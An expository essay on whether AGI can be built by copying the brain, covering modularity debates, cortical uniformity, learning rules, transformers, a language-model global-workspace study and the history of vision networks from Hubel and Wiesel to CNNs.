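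Over a short time, each room of the building behaves almost as if the other rooms weren't there. Over a long time, the other rooms do matter, but only through their average temperatures. An engineer who wanted to reproduce one room could therefore replace the rest of the building with a few slowly changing numbers. A brain circuit would need the same property for someone to take it out and make it work elsewhere.

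Simon expected evolved systems to have this structure, and he argued for it with a story about two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 parts. One watchmaker puts it together in a single sequence, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. The other makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and so on, so an interruption costs him only a little work. If the chance of an interruption at each part is p, the expected number of steps to assemble n parts without one is

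((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

With p = 0.01, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps. The second needs about 10.6 steps for each of his 111 subassemblies, or about 1,170 in all, so he works roughly 2,000 times faster (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000). Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much more quickly if they pass through stable intermediate forms.

The story fits the evolution of complex cells from simpler ones better than it fits brains. An embryo doesn't assemble a brain from finished pieces, and the brains of our ancestors already worked. Biologists have a related argument that applies more directly. If parts are nearly independent, a mutation can change one without damaging the others. A species would adapt slowly if every improvement in its eyesight disrupted its breathing. An injury to one part also need not disable the rest.

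But the same pressure toward separation doesn't apply to perception, memory and planning, which have to work together from moment to moment. Reusing an old circuit for a new purpose also works against separation, because both purposes then depend on the same circuit. So evolution gives some reason to expect separate parts in a brain, but less reason to expect them among the abilities that matter most for AGI.

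Pessoa's figure of 60% doesn't refute Simon either. Near-decomposability concerns how strong and how fast the interactions are, and the figure measures only how many connections exist. Pessoa himself notes that the pathways get weaker with distance. But the number of fibres in a pathway may be a poor guide to its importance, since a small dose of a neuromodulator can change what a large circuit does. Only recordings, lesions and more detailed wiring data can show how strong the interactions are.

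### Feedback and context

Two-way connections are less of a problem than they look. *Not Every Thing Must Go*, a reply to Pessoa by Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard, gives the example of shivering. When the body cools, temperature sensors send signals to the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain, which stops holding back a pathway to the spinal cord. The muscles then contract rapidly, and the heat they produce warms the body and changes the signals from the sensors. No part of this loop is clearly upstream of the rest, but physiologists worked out how it operates by dividing it into parts and asking what each one does.

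They also think Pessoa confuses prediction with explanation. A mechanic often can't predict what a worn part will do to a car, and may need diagnostic tests to find the fault, but the car's parts still explain its behaviour. So failing to predict extinction from the separate regions would not show that the regions have no functions of their own. This seems right, but it helps engineers less than neuroscientists, because an engineer who combines copied parts needs to predict what the combination will do.

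Boone and colleagues concede that the parts may not correspond to familiar categories such as emotion or attention, and they call it a big, open question whether anyone will find the right concepts between the level of cells and the level of behaviour. Pessoa anticipated their main point. He grants that, as the science advances, the short-term memory shared by the two eye-movement areas might turn out to consist of simpler operations, each in its own area, but he expects this kind of explanation to do badly in the long run. Neither side has proved its case, and the thermoregulation example, like the owl's sound localisation, involves a fairly simple function.

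The argument from context has a similar weakness. Burnston argues in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* that a region may have a fixed function to copy even if it does different things on different occasions. Its output can be written as f(x, c), where x is the usual input and c is a signal about the situation. For example, a single rule covers a calculator key that adds in one mode and multiplies in another, and the rule is easy to write down once you know about the mode. Context becomes a serious obstacle when c has to include most of what the rest of the brain is doing.

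### Two cells and two memories

A simple algorithm can be hard to see when each cell mixes several variables. Suppose an animal uses two cells to remember the loudness of a sound, s, and the brightness of a light, d. Cell 1 carries s + d and cell 2 carries s − d. If s = 5 and d = 2, the cells carry 7 and 3.

A researcher who recorded from either cell would find that it responds to both sound and light, and destroying either one would damage both memories. The two numbers are still completely separable, because half the sum of the cells' values is s, (7 + 3)/2 = 5, and half their difference is d, (7 − 3)/2 = 2.

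The same can be true of how the memories change over time. Suppose that at each moment s fades to 90% of its value and d fades to 50%, and that neither affects the other. Written in terms of the cells, the rule becomes

new cell 1 = 0.7·(cell 1) + 0.2·(cell 2)

new cell 2 = 0.2·(cell 1) + 0.7·(cell 2)

Starting from 7 and 3, the cells move to 5.5 and 3.5, which gives s = 4.5 and d = 1, as the two separate rules require. The algorithm consists of two independent fading memories, and an engineer could build either one without the other. An anatomist, however, would see two cells wired to each other in both directions, with activity that neither could produce alone, and could reasonably call them a single functional unit.

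Now change one thing and let the light affect the memory of the sound:

new s = 0.9·s + 0.4·d

If s = 5, the next value of s is 5.3 when d = 2 and 6.9 when d = 6. No rule that takes only s can be correct, however well researchers decode s from the cells. The two variables are therefore intertwined in the algorithm itself, not just in the cells that carry it out. Researchers can sometimes find other combinations of s and d that do change independently, but they still need to know d to recover s.

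The plan can still work in this case, because the engineer can build a component for s that accepts d as an input. Dependence is easy to handle when it passes through a few known signals. If s also affects d, the two components can send each other one number at every step, as the muscles and the hypothalamus do through body temperature.

Supplying a component's outside signals gets difficult when there are many of them, they change as fast as the component's own state, and they depend on what the component has just done. If a component keeps track of 1,000 numbers and needs three slowly changing numbers from outside, an engineer can supply them. If it needs 900, each of which depends on the component's previous output and on hundreds of other numbers elsewhere, then building the component means building most of the brain as well. That is close to whole brain emulation, which the plan was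 meant to avoid.

So the objection holds only if the brain's functions, and not only its cells or areas, depend on one another in this dense, fast and mutual way. Most of Pessoa's examples don't show this. Two areas that share a short-term memory could make up one component, which takes in a location and puts out an eye movement. That would be a problem for Brodmann's map, but not for an engineer who isn't trying to copy an area. Loss of training is also a smaller problem than it seemed, as long as engineers copy the steps of an algorithm and let their own system learn its connection strengths. Engineers can test whether parts built this way work together.

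The plan also doesn't require every detail of the brain to be separable. Xaq Pitkow, a computational neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in the interview *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains* (Middlebrooks, 2025) that only the brain's principles can be understood, as opposed to its "cluges", the awkward fixes that evolution left behind. An engineer could copy the principles and leave out the fixes, which would work for abilities that depend mainly on principles. But if abstract thought depends mainly on thousands of interdependent fixes, the objection holds there even if it fails for vision and shivering.

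## Copying how the brain learns, or leaving the brain aside

An artificial neural network can be as intertwined as the systems Pessoa describes and still come from a short training procedure. If brains develop in a similar way, engineers could ignore the finished circuits and copy the brain's learning algorithm, its rule for changing with experience. Other researchers doubt that engineers need the brain's algorithms, because engineers usually find good algorithms before neuroscientists do.

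### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Most of the biological support for copying the brain's learning algorithm comes from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex works in basically the same way. The American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed it in 1978. In the 1950s he had recorded from the cortex of cats and found that the cells in a vertical stack, which he called a column, tend to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. Columns in the areas for vision, hearing and movement look broadly alike, so Mountcastle concluded that the areas differ mainly in where their inputs come from and where their outputs go.

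Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT tested a consequence of this idea by sending signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex of ferrets. In newborn ferrets, they destroyed some of the areas that normally receive fibres from the eyes, and cut the input from the ears to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. The fibres from the eyes grew into this part of the thalamus, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex. As the ferrets matured, many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in a normal visual cortex do.

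In 2000 the team reported that the ferrets could see with this pathway. They had rewired only one hemisphere and taught the animals to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light. When the team showed a light that only the rewired hemisphere could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The auditory cortex can therefore learn to handle vision, which would be surprising if evolution had built it for sound alone. But the ferrets saw less detail through the rewired pathway, and the cells' preferred angles formed a less orderly map than in a normal visual cortex. The experiments involved only sensory areas, so they don't show whether the areas for planning or language use the same algorithm.

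In *My computational framework for the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes builds a theory of the whole brain on cortical uniformity, the idea that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, runs more or less one learning algorithm everywhere. He also thinks the neocortex starts out knowing nothing, like an artificial network with random weights. People can learn about the parts of a rocket engine, which evolution can't have prepared them for, and Byrnes asks why the same kind of learning shouldn't account for everything else the neocortex knows. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and his main reason for believing it is his own theory of how the algorithm works.

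He makes two qualifications. The genome lays down a rough wiring plan between regions, which speeds up learning by bringing related signals together, such as commands to the toes and the sense of where the toes are. The algorithm also has settings that differ from region to region. A simple learning rule shows how much the settings alone can do. Suppose that two regions both estimate how likely event C is to follow events A and B, and that both correct their estimate each time with

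new estimate = old estimate + α·(outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if C follows and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the speed of learning. Both regions start at 0. After two appearances of A, B, C, a region with α = 0.5 expects C with a probability of 0.75, while a region with α = 0.05 expects it with a probability of only 0.10. After 72 appearances, both are close to certain. If C then fails to follow on the next two occasions, the fast learner drops to 0.25 and the slow one only to 0.88. The higher α suits patterns that change often, and the lower α suits stable patterns. A researcher who recorded from the two regions might well think they ran different algorithms.

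### Why Byrnes thinks the mess doesn't matter

Byrnes doesn't expect neuroscientists to work out the low-level details of any brain, even the simplest worm's, in the foreseeable future. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he compares those details to a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in 1996. The circuit used only 37 logic gates for a task that seems impossible with so few. It ran differently on nominally identical chips and seems to have relied on stray electrical effects that no designer would have used. Neurons also have many physical side effects, and evolution has had far longer to exploit them.

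But Byrnes thinks engineers can ignore most of this. After decades of work, researchers still can't fully explain the thirty-odd neurons of the crustacean stomach circuit. The circuit produces a rhythm, which Byrnes can do with one line of Python. He concludes that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons, because human intelligence is a known list of abilities. Any detail of the worm, by contrast, might be an accident, or might help in a situation that comes up once in five generations.

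Turning a known function into working code is harder than the rhythm example suggests. Telling a cat from a dog is a clear function, but programmers failed for decades to write it by hand. They succeeded when they gave a learning algorithm many labelled pictures. So for perception, language and most other abilities that AGI needs, Byrnes's argument only works together with his claim about the neocortex. A short learning algorithm has to produce the complicated content so that nobody has to write it.

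Byrnes says the innate circuits are different. On his account, the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other structures below the neocortex supply its drives, mainly by sending it rewards. They detect a few things that mattered to our ancestors, such as faces, spiders and sweet tastes. A circuit that rewards a baby's neocortex for looking at faces, for example, gives it plenty of practice at recognising them. But these older structures do not represent bets or debts, so it is hard to see how they could send the right signal when someone loses money he owes to a loan shark. Byrnes thinks little is known about how they do it.

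He is also much less sure that anyone can describe these circuits neatly. A reflex might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in another 499, in which case it would have no tidy purpose to discover. He thinks copies of human social instincts would help engineers give an AGI aims that suit people, though he doesn't think AGI needs them. He wants researchers to work out the innate circuits before the neocortex.

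### How many algorithms?

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then the head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was writing a blog post about transformative AI and wanted to claim that the brain might use only a few basic algorithms. He asked Adam Marblestone, who co-proposed the catalogue of elementary computations, whether neuroscientists considered this possible. They agreed that it was an open question (Marblestone and Karnofsky, 2016, *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*). Marblestone added that a "small" number might mean 20 rather than one, and that he would count 20 or 30 as small because neuroscientists could hope to understand them all and how they interact.

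Marblestone also distinguished three claims that people often conflate. The first is that all areas of the cortex carry out the same computation on their inputs, moment by moment. The second is that they share only a learning rule, which produces different computations in different areas, as one training method can produce a network that recognises faces and another that translates French. The third is that they share only a format for exchanging signals. He thought a common format the most plausible, a common learning rule the next most plausible, and a common computation the least. Byrnes's argument requires only a common learning rule.

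The evidence against uniformity comes mostly from anatomy and genetics. The cortical layer that receives most of the input from the thalamus is thick in the visual cortex and hard to make out in the motor cortex. Marcus and colleagues pointed to the large differences in spine counts. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted cells from two distant parts of the mouse cortex by which genes were active. Nearly all types of inhibitory cell, which quieten their neighbours, appeared in both places, but most types of excitatory cell appeared in only one. Marblestone expected something like this because evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copies, as it did with hands and feet.

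These findings make a common computation unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a common learning rule, because Byrnes can treat many of the differences as settings of the same rule. It is unclear how many differences he can treat this way before "one algorithm" stops meaning anything, and nobody can settle this by comparing the learning rules of different areas until those rules are known. Outside the cortex, Marblestone listed the basal ganglia (involved in decisions and learning from reward), the thalamus and the hippocampus as structures that may need their own algorithms.

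Marblestone had already moved on from the catalogue by then. He told Karnofsky that it might be better to ask which learning rules the brain uses than which computations it performs. He and other collaborators were writing an essay proposing that one powerful algorithm does most of the brain's learning, and that the brain supplies it with many different "cost functions", the errors that the algorithm reduces. On that view, much of what evolution added to the brain is a set of things to learn.

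Anyone who wants to copy the brain's learning algorithm still has nothing definite to copy. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, reports that the precise rule by which synapses change remains unknown. The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, the method that trains most artificial networks. To adjust a unit inside a network, backpropagation works out the unit's share of the blame for the errors at the output. If the unit connects to output j with weight wⱼ, and that output has error eⱼ, then

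share of the blame = Σⱼ wⱼ·eⱼ

With outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.3 and errors of 1 and 2, a neuron's share of the error is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. To compute this, the errors have to travel back through the same weights that carried the signals forward, but synapses generally carry signals only one way. Feedback alignment, one of the substitutes for backpropagation that Etter reviews, sends the errors back through fixed random weights instead. The forward weights adjust to the random ones until the feedback becomes useful, and the network learns surprisingly well. Several other substitutes also work in software, so showing that a rule works and looks biologically possible doesn't show that the brain uses it.

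The uncertainty hasn't deterred investors. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish raised the money in June at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of it from Bezos. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded the company in 2025. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and to study cortical columns, where one would look for an algorithm that the whole cortex repeats.

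Flourish's stated goals are more modest than AGI. It wants to cut AI's energy use by more than a factor of ten and build a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, though researchers have debated for much longer what columns do and whether they have a specific function.

### Theory first

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024), Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, argues that people looking for AI algorithms in brain data have the order of discovery backwards. He says researchers can't identify a computational principle from a recording unless they already have a theory of what kind of structure to look for. Software that finds patterns automatically doesn't remove the need for a theory, because someone still has to interpret its output.

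Neuroscientists have usually borrowed their theories from other fields. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for telephone lines and other communication channels, led to the idea that sensory cells encode their inputs efficiently. Physicists' work on large collections of interacting particles led to models in which a memory is a stable pattern of activity. Gershman also examines two commonly cited examples of borrowing in the other direction, image-recognition networks and learning from reward, and concludes that neuroscience gave engineers only loose inspiration in both.

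The owl's sound localisation fits Gershman's argument well. Jeffress proposed his row of detectors decades before anyone traced such a circuit in an owl, and the researchers who traced it knew what to look for. Marr made much the same complaint about the hand-detecting neurons. Gershman's argument shows that data aren't enough, but they still matter, because recordings can surprise theorists and give them something new to explain, as grid cells did in 2005.

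Defenders of brain-inspired AI can reply that they never meant to copy every detail. Gershman accepts that, but he thinks only someone who already has a computational theory can tell which details to copy. Byrnes might not object, since he also wants neuroscientists to start with an idea of what useful algorithms look like.

Gershman proposes that engineers use the brain to check algorithms rather than expect it to supply them. If engineers devise an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence. He calls such evidence neither necessary nor sufficient. It helps most when several algorithms do about equally well on the usual tests, because the brain then provides another test.

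Gershman's example of convergence is randomness. A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from one occasion to the next. Engineers already used random numbers to escape poor solutions, to estimate probabilities by drawing samples and to try out new actions, and neuroscientists have adopted these uses as hypotheses about why neurons vary. Gershman thinks biology can also guide efforts to save energy. Because a brain needs only the wattage of a light bulb, he suggested the same limit for computing at Harvard's Kempner Institute for the study of intelligence when it was being set up, but the directors didn't adopt it.

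Gershman's argument about data makes convergence weaker evidence than it appears. If neuroscientists can see only what their theories prepare them to see, and they take those theories from engineers, they will tend to find engineers' algorithms in the brain. Algorithms nobody has thought of might fit the recordings equally well. Convergence is much more convincing when the engineers' algorithm makes a specific, correct prediction that could easily have been wrong.

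### Transformers and the bitter lesson

The most successful recent AI systems resemble the brain less than their predecessors did, as the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano describes in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* (The Transmitter). A decade ago, the obvious way to process speech or text was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary in its activity, somewhat as a brain does. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and the field quickly switched to it.

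A transformer keeps no running summary. At each step it works from the whole text so far, with each word labeled by position, so the text itself is its working memory. Buonomano says it has no memory of previous steps, which is a slight overstatement because it can reuse the intermediate results it computed for earlier words. It also has no sense of time. According to Buonomano, ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program to do the waiting.

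Recurrent networks lost out to transformers partly because the recurrence they share with the brain made them hard to train. The error at the end of a text has to pass back through every earlier step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, the error shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, and early words have almost no influence on learning. If the factor is 1.1, the error grows to nearly 14,000 times its original size. A transformer avoids this because it links any two words directly.

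The links don't look much like anything in the brain either. In most networks, each connection multiplies a signal by a weight that stays fixed while the network runs. In a transformer's "attention" mechanism, the network computes one list of numbers for each of two words and multiplies the lists together to set how much one word affects the other. Both lists depend on the current text, and Buonomano calls multiplying them awkward for neurons. It may still be possible, because neurons can adjust one another's responses, as in gain control. Quanta Magazine quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb as saying that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

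Buonomano expects AI and neuroscience to keep diverging because digital computers can easily perform operations that neurons can't. Engineers are trying newer recurrent networks, partly to save energy, but these don't imitate the brain closely either.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years, AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human ideas of good play, and much the same happened in Go and speech recognition. Sutton recommended that researchers stop building in what they think minds contain, such as ideas about space and objects, and build in only general methods,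 above all search and learning, that can find such things.

Sutton's lesson counts most against a catalogue of elementary computations, because that would be a list of what minds contain. It counts much less against Byrnes's proposal to copy a general method of learning. Sutton's examples come from problems where computing power kept getting cheaper and engineers already had a general method to scale up. They don't show where to find a new general method when the existing ones fall short, and the brain is one place to look.

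### A workspace that nobody designed

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published evidence that its language models had developed something like the global workspace that neuroscientists attribute to the brain. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the brain run side by side without our awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that all of them can read, and a person can then talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. The theory has plenty of critics, but its claim about how information flows is clear.

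Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the same division in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a long list of numbers, h. The team calculated how a small change in h at a given layer would alter the numbers at the final layer, both for the current word and for later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers J. The model already has a table W that turns its final numbers into a score for every word, so, apart from a rescaling step,

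word scores = W·J·h

The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to say, now or later. The averaging matters because a pattern of activity might lead to the word "lemon" in one odd text without standing for lemons in general. The team used the name "J-space" for the part of the activity that this method picks out. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer.

The method selects for what the model could put into words, so it isn't surprising that the J-space affects what the model reports. When the team asked the model to think of a sport, the J-space contained "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". After they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. They also split the model's internal pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held a median of only 6–7% of the variation, and a part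 outside it. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size to the outside part.

The same small part of the activity also takes part in reasoning. When the team told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the J-space and then "seven" at later layers, though neither word was in the text. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes another test, in which the model read a passage in Spanish and the team replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model then called the passage French and gave the country's old currency as the franc, but it kept writing in fluent Spanish. When the team suppressed the most active J-space contents, most basic abilities survived but flexible reasoning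 suffered. This is close to the division between deliberate and automatic processing that the theory describes in people.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the version of the theory that inspired the work, so they have a stake in it. They also exchanged questions with one of the paper's authors while it was in progress. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited their commentary. They still list several differences between the brain and the model. Information seems to enter the brain's workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, which they call ignition, and the evidence for this in the model is partial. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops, while a transformer passes each word through its layers once. They also expect the brain to have special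 cells for the workspace, whereas the J-space is spread over the same units as everything else.

Gurnee and colleagues add that a transformer has no clearly separate input processors for a workspace to connect. Their method can only name concepts that are single items in the model's vocabulary, and they don't know how information gets into the J-space. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face blog post, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method, but the example is far from a test of the main claims.

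If the result holds up, it is unusual evidence of convergence. Engineers had earlier proposed building a workspace into neural networks, but nobody built one into Claude, and training didn't explicitly reward the model for having one. A workspace may simply be a good solution for any system that has to pass intermediate results to many different processes. But brains and language models aren't fully independent cases, because the models learn from text written by people, and the way people reason may leave traces in what they write. The team also set out to look for a workspace, and by Gershman's argument, people who look for a particular structure are more likely to find it than a rival nobody has thought of. Someone with a different theory of the mind might describe the same activity differently.

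### Two answers to intertwining

Byrnes can accept nearly everything Pessoa says about the adult brain. If memory, perception and planning depend heavily on one another, that dependence is mostly learned, and a machine with the right learning algorithm would develop its own version. Pessoa's objection then applies to the learning algorithm. In Byrnes's account, the algorithm has a fairly narrow interface with the innate circuits, which send it rewards and a few other signals without interpreting what it has learned. This is close to the near-decomposability Simon expected.

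Etter gives some reason to doubt that the interface is so narrow. He describes inhibitory cells that block learning at a neuron's synapses until signals about context and reward arrive together, and he suggests that the brain may not keep its global and local error signals separate. An engineer might have to copy the learning rule, the signals that control it and the regional settings together, which would take much more than one line of code but far less than copying the adult brain.

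Gershman and Buonomano don't need an answer in order to build AI, because they don't propose to take anything out of the brain. Intertwining would still limit the use of the brain as a check, since neuroscientists can't confirm that the brain uses an algorithm if they can't describe what the brain does in terms of algorithms. The comparison with the global workspace partly avoided this difficulty because it concerned which information a system can report and reason with, and didn't require the two systems to have matching parts. Gershman and Buonomano's approach can't help engineers with problems they are still stuck on, such as continual learning.

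## Vision: what AI took from the visual cortex

Image recognition is the usual example of engineers taking an algorithm from the brain, and its history is clear enough to check. In people and monkeys, signals from the eyes travel through the thalamus to the visual cortex, at the back of the head. They arrive first at an area called V1, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to complicated shapes and whole objects.

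### From cats to convolutional networks

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from V1 in cats, and the cells did not respond to the spots of light they showed the animals. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes how, after several hours with one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument that projected images into the cat's eye, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint moving line cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot.

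*Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) described how cells in this part of the visual cortex respond to light in different parts of their receptive fields. A cell's receptive field is the part of the view that affects it. Hubel and Wiesel then recorded from forty more anaesthetised cats and sorted the cells into two main types in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962). A simple cell responds to an edge or bar at a particular angle in a particular place. Light excites it in some parts of its receptive field and inhibits it in others, and adding up these effects predicts its response fairly well. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but it responds wherever in its receptive field the bar falls.

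Hubel and Wiesel suggested how the brain could build simple and complex cells. If several cells in the thalamus respond to spots that lie along a line, a cell that adds up their signals will respond to a bar along that line, which makes it a simple cell. If several simple cells prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions, a cell that fires when any of them fires is a complex cell.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this proposal into a program. In *Neocognitron* (1980), he wanted a network that would recognise a pattern wherever it appeared. His previous network had treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns, and most methods for reading printed characters at the time had similar trouble.

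The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. Fukushima grouped the S-cells into planes. All the cells in a plane have the same pattern of input connections, shifted to different positions, so they detect the same feature in different places. A C-cell responds if any of a small group of neighbouring S-cells in one plane responds. When the feature moves slightly, a different S-cell in the group responds, so the C-cell continues to respond. The next layer of S-cells detects combinations of these features, and this pattern continues up to a last layer where each cell responds to one whole pattern at any position.

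Hubel and Wiesel had not described cells for whole objects, so Fukushima extended their hierarchy to higher levels. He justified this partly by citing monkey neurons that respond to the shape of a hand. Marr had found these neurons useless for writing a hand detector, but Fukushima took them as a sign that the hierarchy continues. He relied on learning to produce the detectors and didn't try to work out how the neurons detect hands.

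Fukushima's network learned without labels. Each time he presented a pattern, the program picked out the most active S-cells, strengthened the inputs that had driven them, and made the same changes to every other cell in their planes. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses change together in this way, or how they could. He also knew that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy was too simple, since some complex cells receive signals directly from the thalamus.

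In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the layers and the identical connections but trained them with backpropagation, which the brain probably doesn't use. Their network read handwritten digits from zip codes. Its 64,660 connections shared 9,760 adjustable weights. Networks of this kind are now called convolutional networks.

### What sharing weights saves

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. The unit at row i and column j computes

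output(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b)·input(i + a, j + b))

where the sum runs over the filter's rows a and columns b, and f is a simple function that usually replaces negative totals with zero. Take an image of 28×28 pixels and a 3×3 filter. The filter fits in 26 positions across and 26 down, so the layer has 676 units. The number of weights, leaving out constants, depends on how the units connect to the 784 pixels:

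| Connections | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit to every pixel | 784 × 676 | 529,984 |
| Every unit to its own 3×3 patch | 9 × 676 | 6,084 |
| The same, with all units sharing one filter | 9 | 9 |

Connecting each unit only to a small patch cuts the number of weights by a factor of 87, and sharing those weights across all units cuts it by a further factor of 676. The ratios are the same in real layers, which have many filters. Sharing also makes better use of the training images, because an edge anywhere in any image adjusts the same nine weights.

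The local connections in convolutional networks match what Hubel and Wiesel found, but the weight sharing does not, as Gershman points out in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*. In Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper, receptive fields ranged from 4° to 10° across, while the area of sharpest vision covers only about 1°. Some fields had long, narrow centres with wide flanks, and others had the reverse. Some cells responded to the left eye, some to the right and some to both. Hubel and Wiesel later found that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze. The cells are therefore not shifted copies of one another. Gershman concludes that convolutional networks contradicted the biology from the beginning and worked well partly for that reason.

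V1 does not contain exact copies of each detector, but it does have detectors for all angles at nearly every position, which is roughly what a set of filters provides. A network with exact copies is a simplified version of that. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net* (2021), a neuroscientist's blog post, calls weight sharing and the resulting maps of features "crude approximations" of the layout of the cortex. The simplification comes from the task, since a letter is the same letter wherever it appears on the page, and a detector that helps in one place should help everywhere. This reasoning belongs to Marr's computational level, and an engineer could have worked it out without studying the brain. An engineer who copied V1 more faithfully would have had to learn hundreds of times as many weights.

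### HMAX and what overtook it

HMAX, the program Hassabis cited in 2010 as an example to follow, matched the recordings more closely than LeCun's network did. Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published it in 1999. In later versions, the bottom layer has fixed filters for bars of several angles and sizes, chosen to resemble simple cells. The next layer imitates complex cells by taking the largest response among filters for the same angle at nearby positions and sizes.

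Suppose four neighbouring detectors respond to a bar with 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0. The maximum is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 if the bar moves to the next detector. The average would be 0.3, but four weak responses of 0.3 would give the same average, so it wouldn't distinguish a clear bar from faint clutter. Higher layers compare the result with stored fragments of images. Only the last stage, a simple classifier, learns from labelled examples.

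In 2007 Thomas Serre, Aude Oliva and Poggio tested HMAX against people who had to say whether a flashed photograph contained an animal. HMAX and people did about equally well when another image followed quickly enough to interrupt people's processing, but people did better when they had more time.

Five years later a convolutional network called AlexNet won an annual competition for recognising objects in photographs. It had been trained end to end on 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many of the filters in AlexNet's first layer learned to respond to bars and edges at different angles, much like the filters that HMAX's designers had copied from V1, which were the part of HMAX based most directly on recordings. Training also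 produced much better features than HMAX's for the middle layers, where neuroscientists could offer engineers little guidance.

Trained networks also replaced HMAX as a model of the brain. Daniel Yamins and his colleagues found that units in a network trained to recognise objects respond to images much as IT neurons do. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that these units matched the neurons better than those of a network trained directly to predict neural recordings. The discovery fits Gershman's view that neuroscientists usually borrow their theories from other fields, and AlexNet's win fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

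### A fixed copy of V1

Copying V1 can still improve a trained network in some respects. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) studied adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image by altering it in ways too small for people to notice. Across 30 networks, those whose units better predicted the responses of V1 neurons also tended to resist attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85. So they replaced the first block of several networks with a fixed model of V1 and trained the rest as usual.

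Their model, the VOneBlock, has 512 channels, half for simple cells and half for complex cells. The angles, sizes and shapes of the filters follow distributions measured in monkeys. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a striped pattern shifts by an angle θ within its cycle, the two filters give A·cos θ and A·sin θ, and

(A·cos θ)² + (A·sin θ)² = A²

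so the complex cell gives the same response wherever the stripes fall. The block then adds random noise whose variance equals the unit's activity, as is roughly true of real neurons. A unit with an activity of 4 therefore varies with a standard deviation of 2.

The team compared three versions of ResNet50, a standard convolutional network: the original, one that uses the VOneBlock, and one that others had trained on attacked images, a common defence. The attackers could use the network's weights to design their alterations. The corrupted images had ordinary damage such as noise, blur or fog.

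| Network | Clean images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet50 trained on attacked images | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
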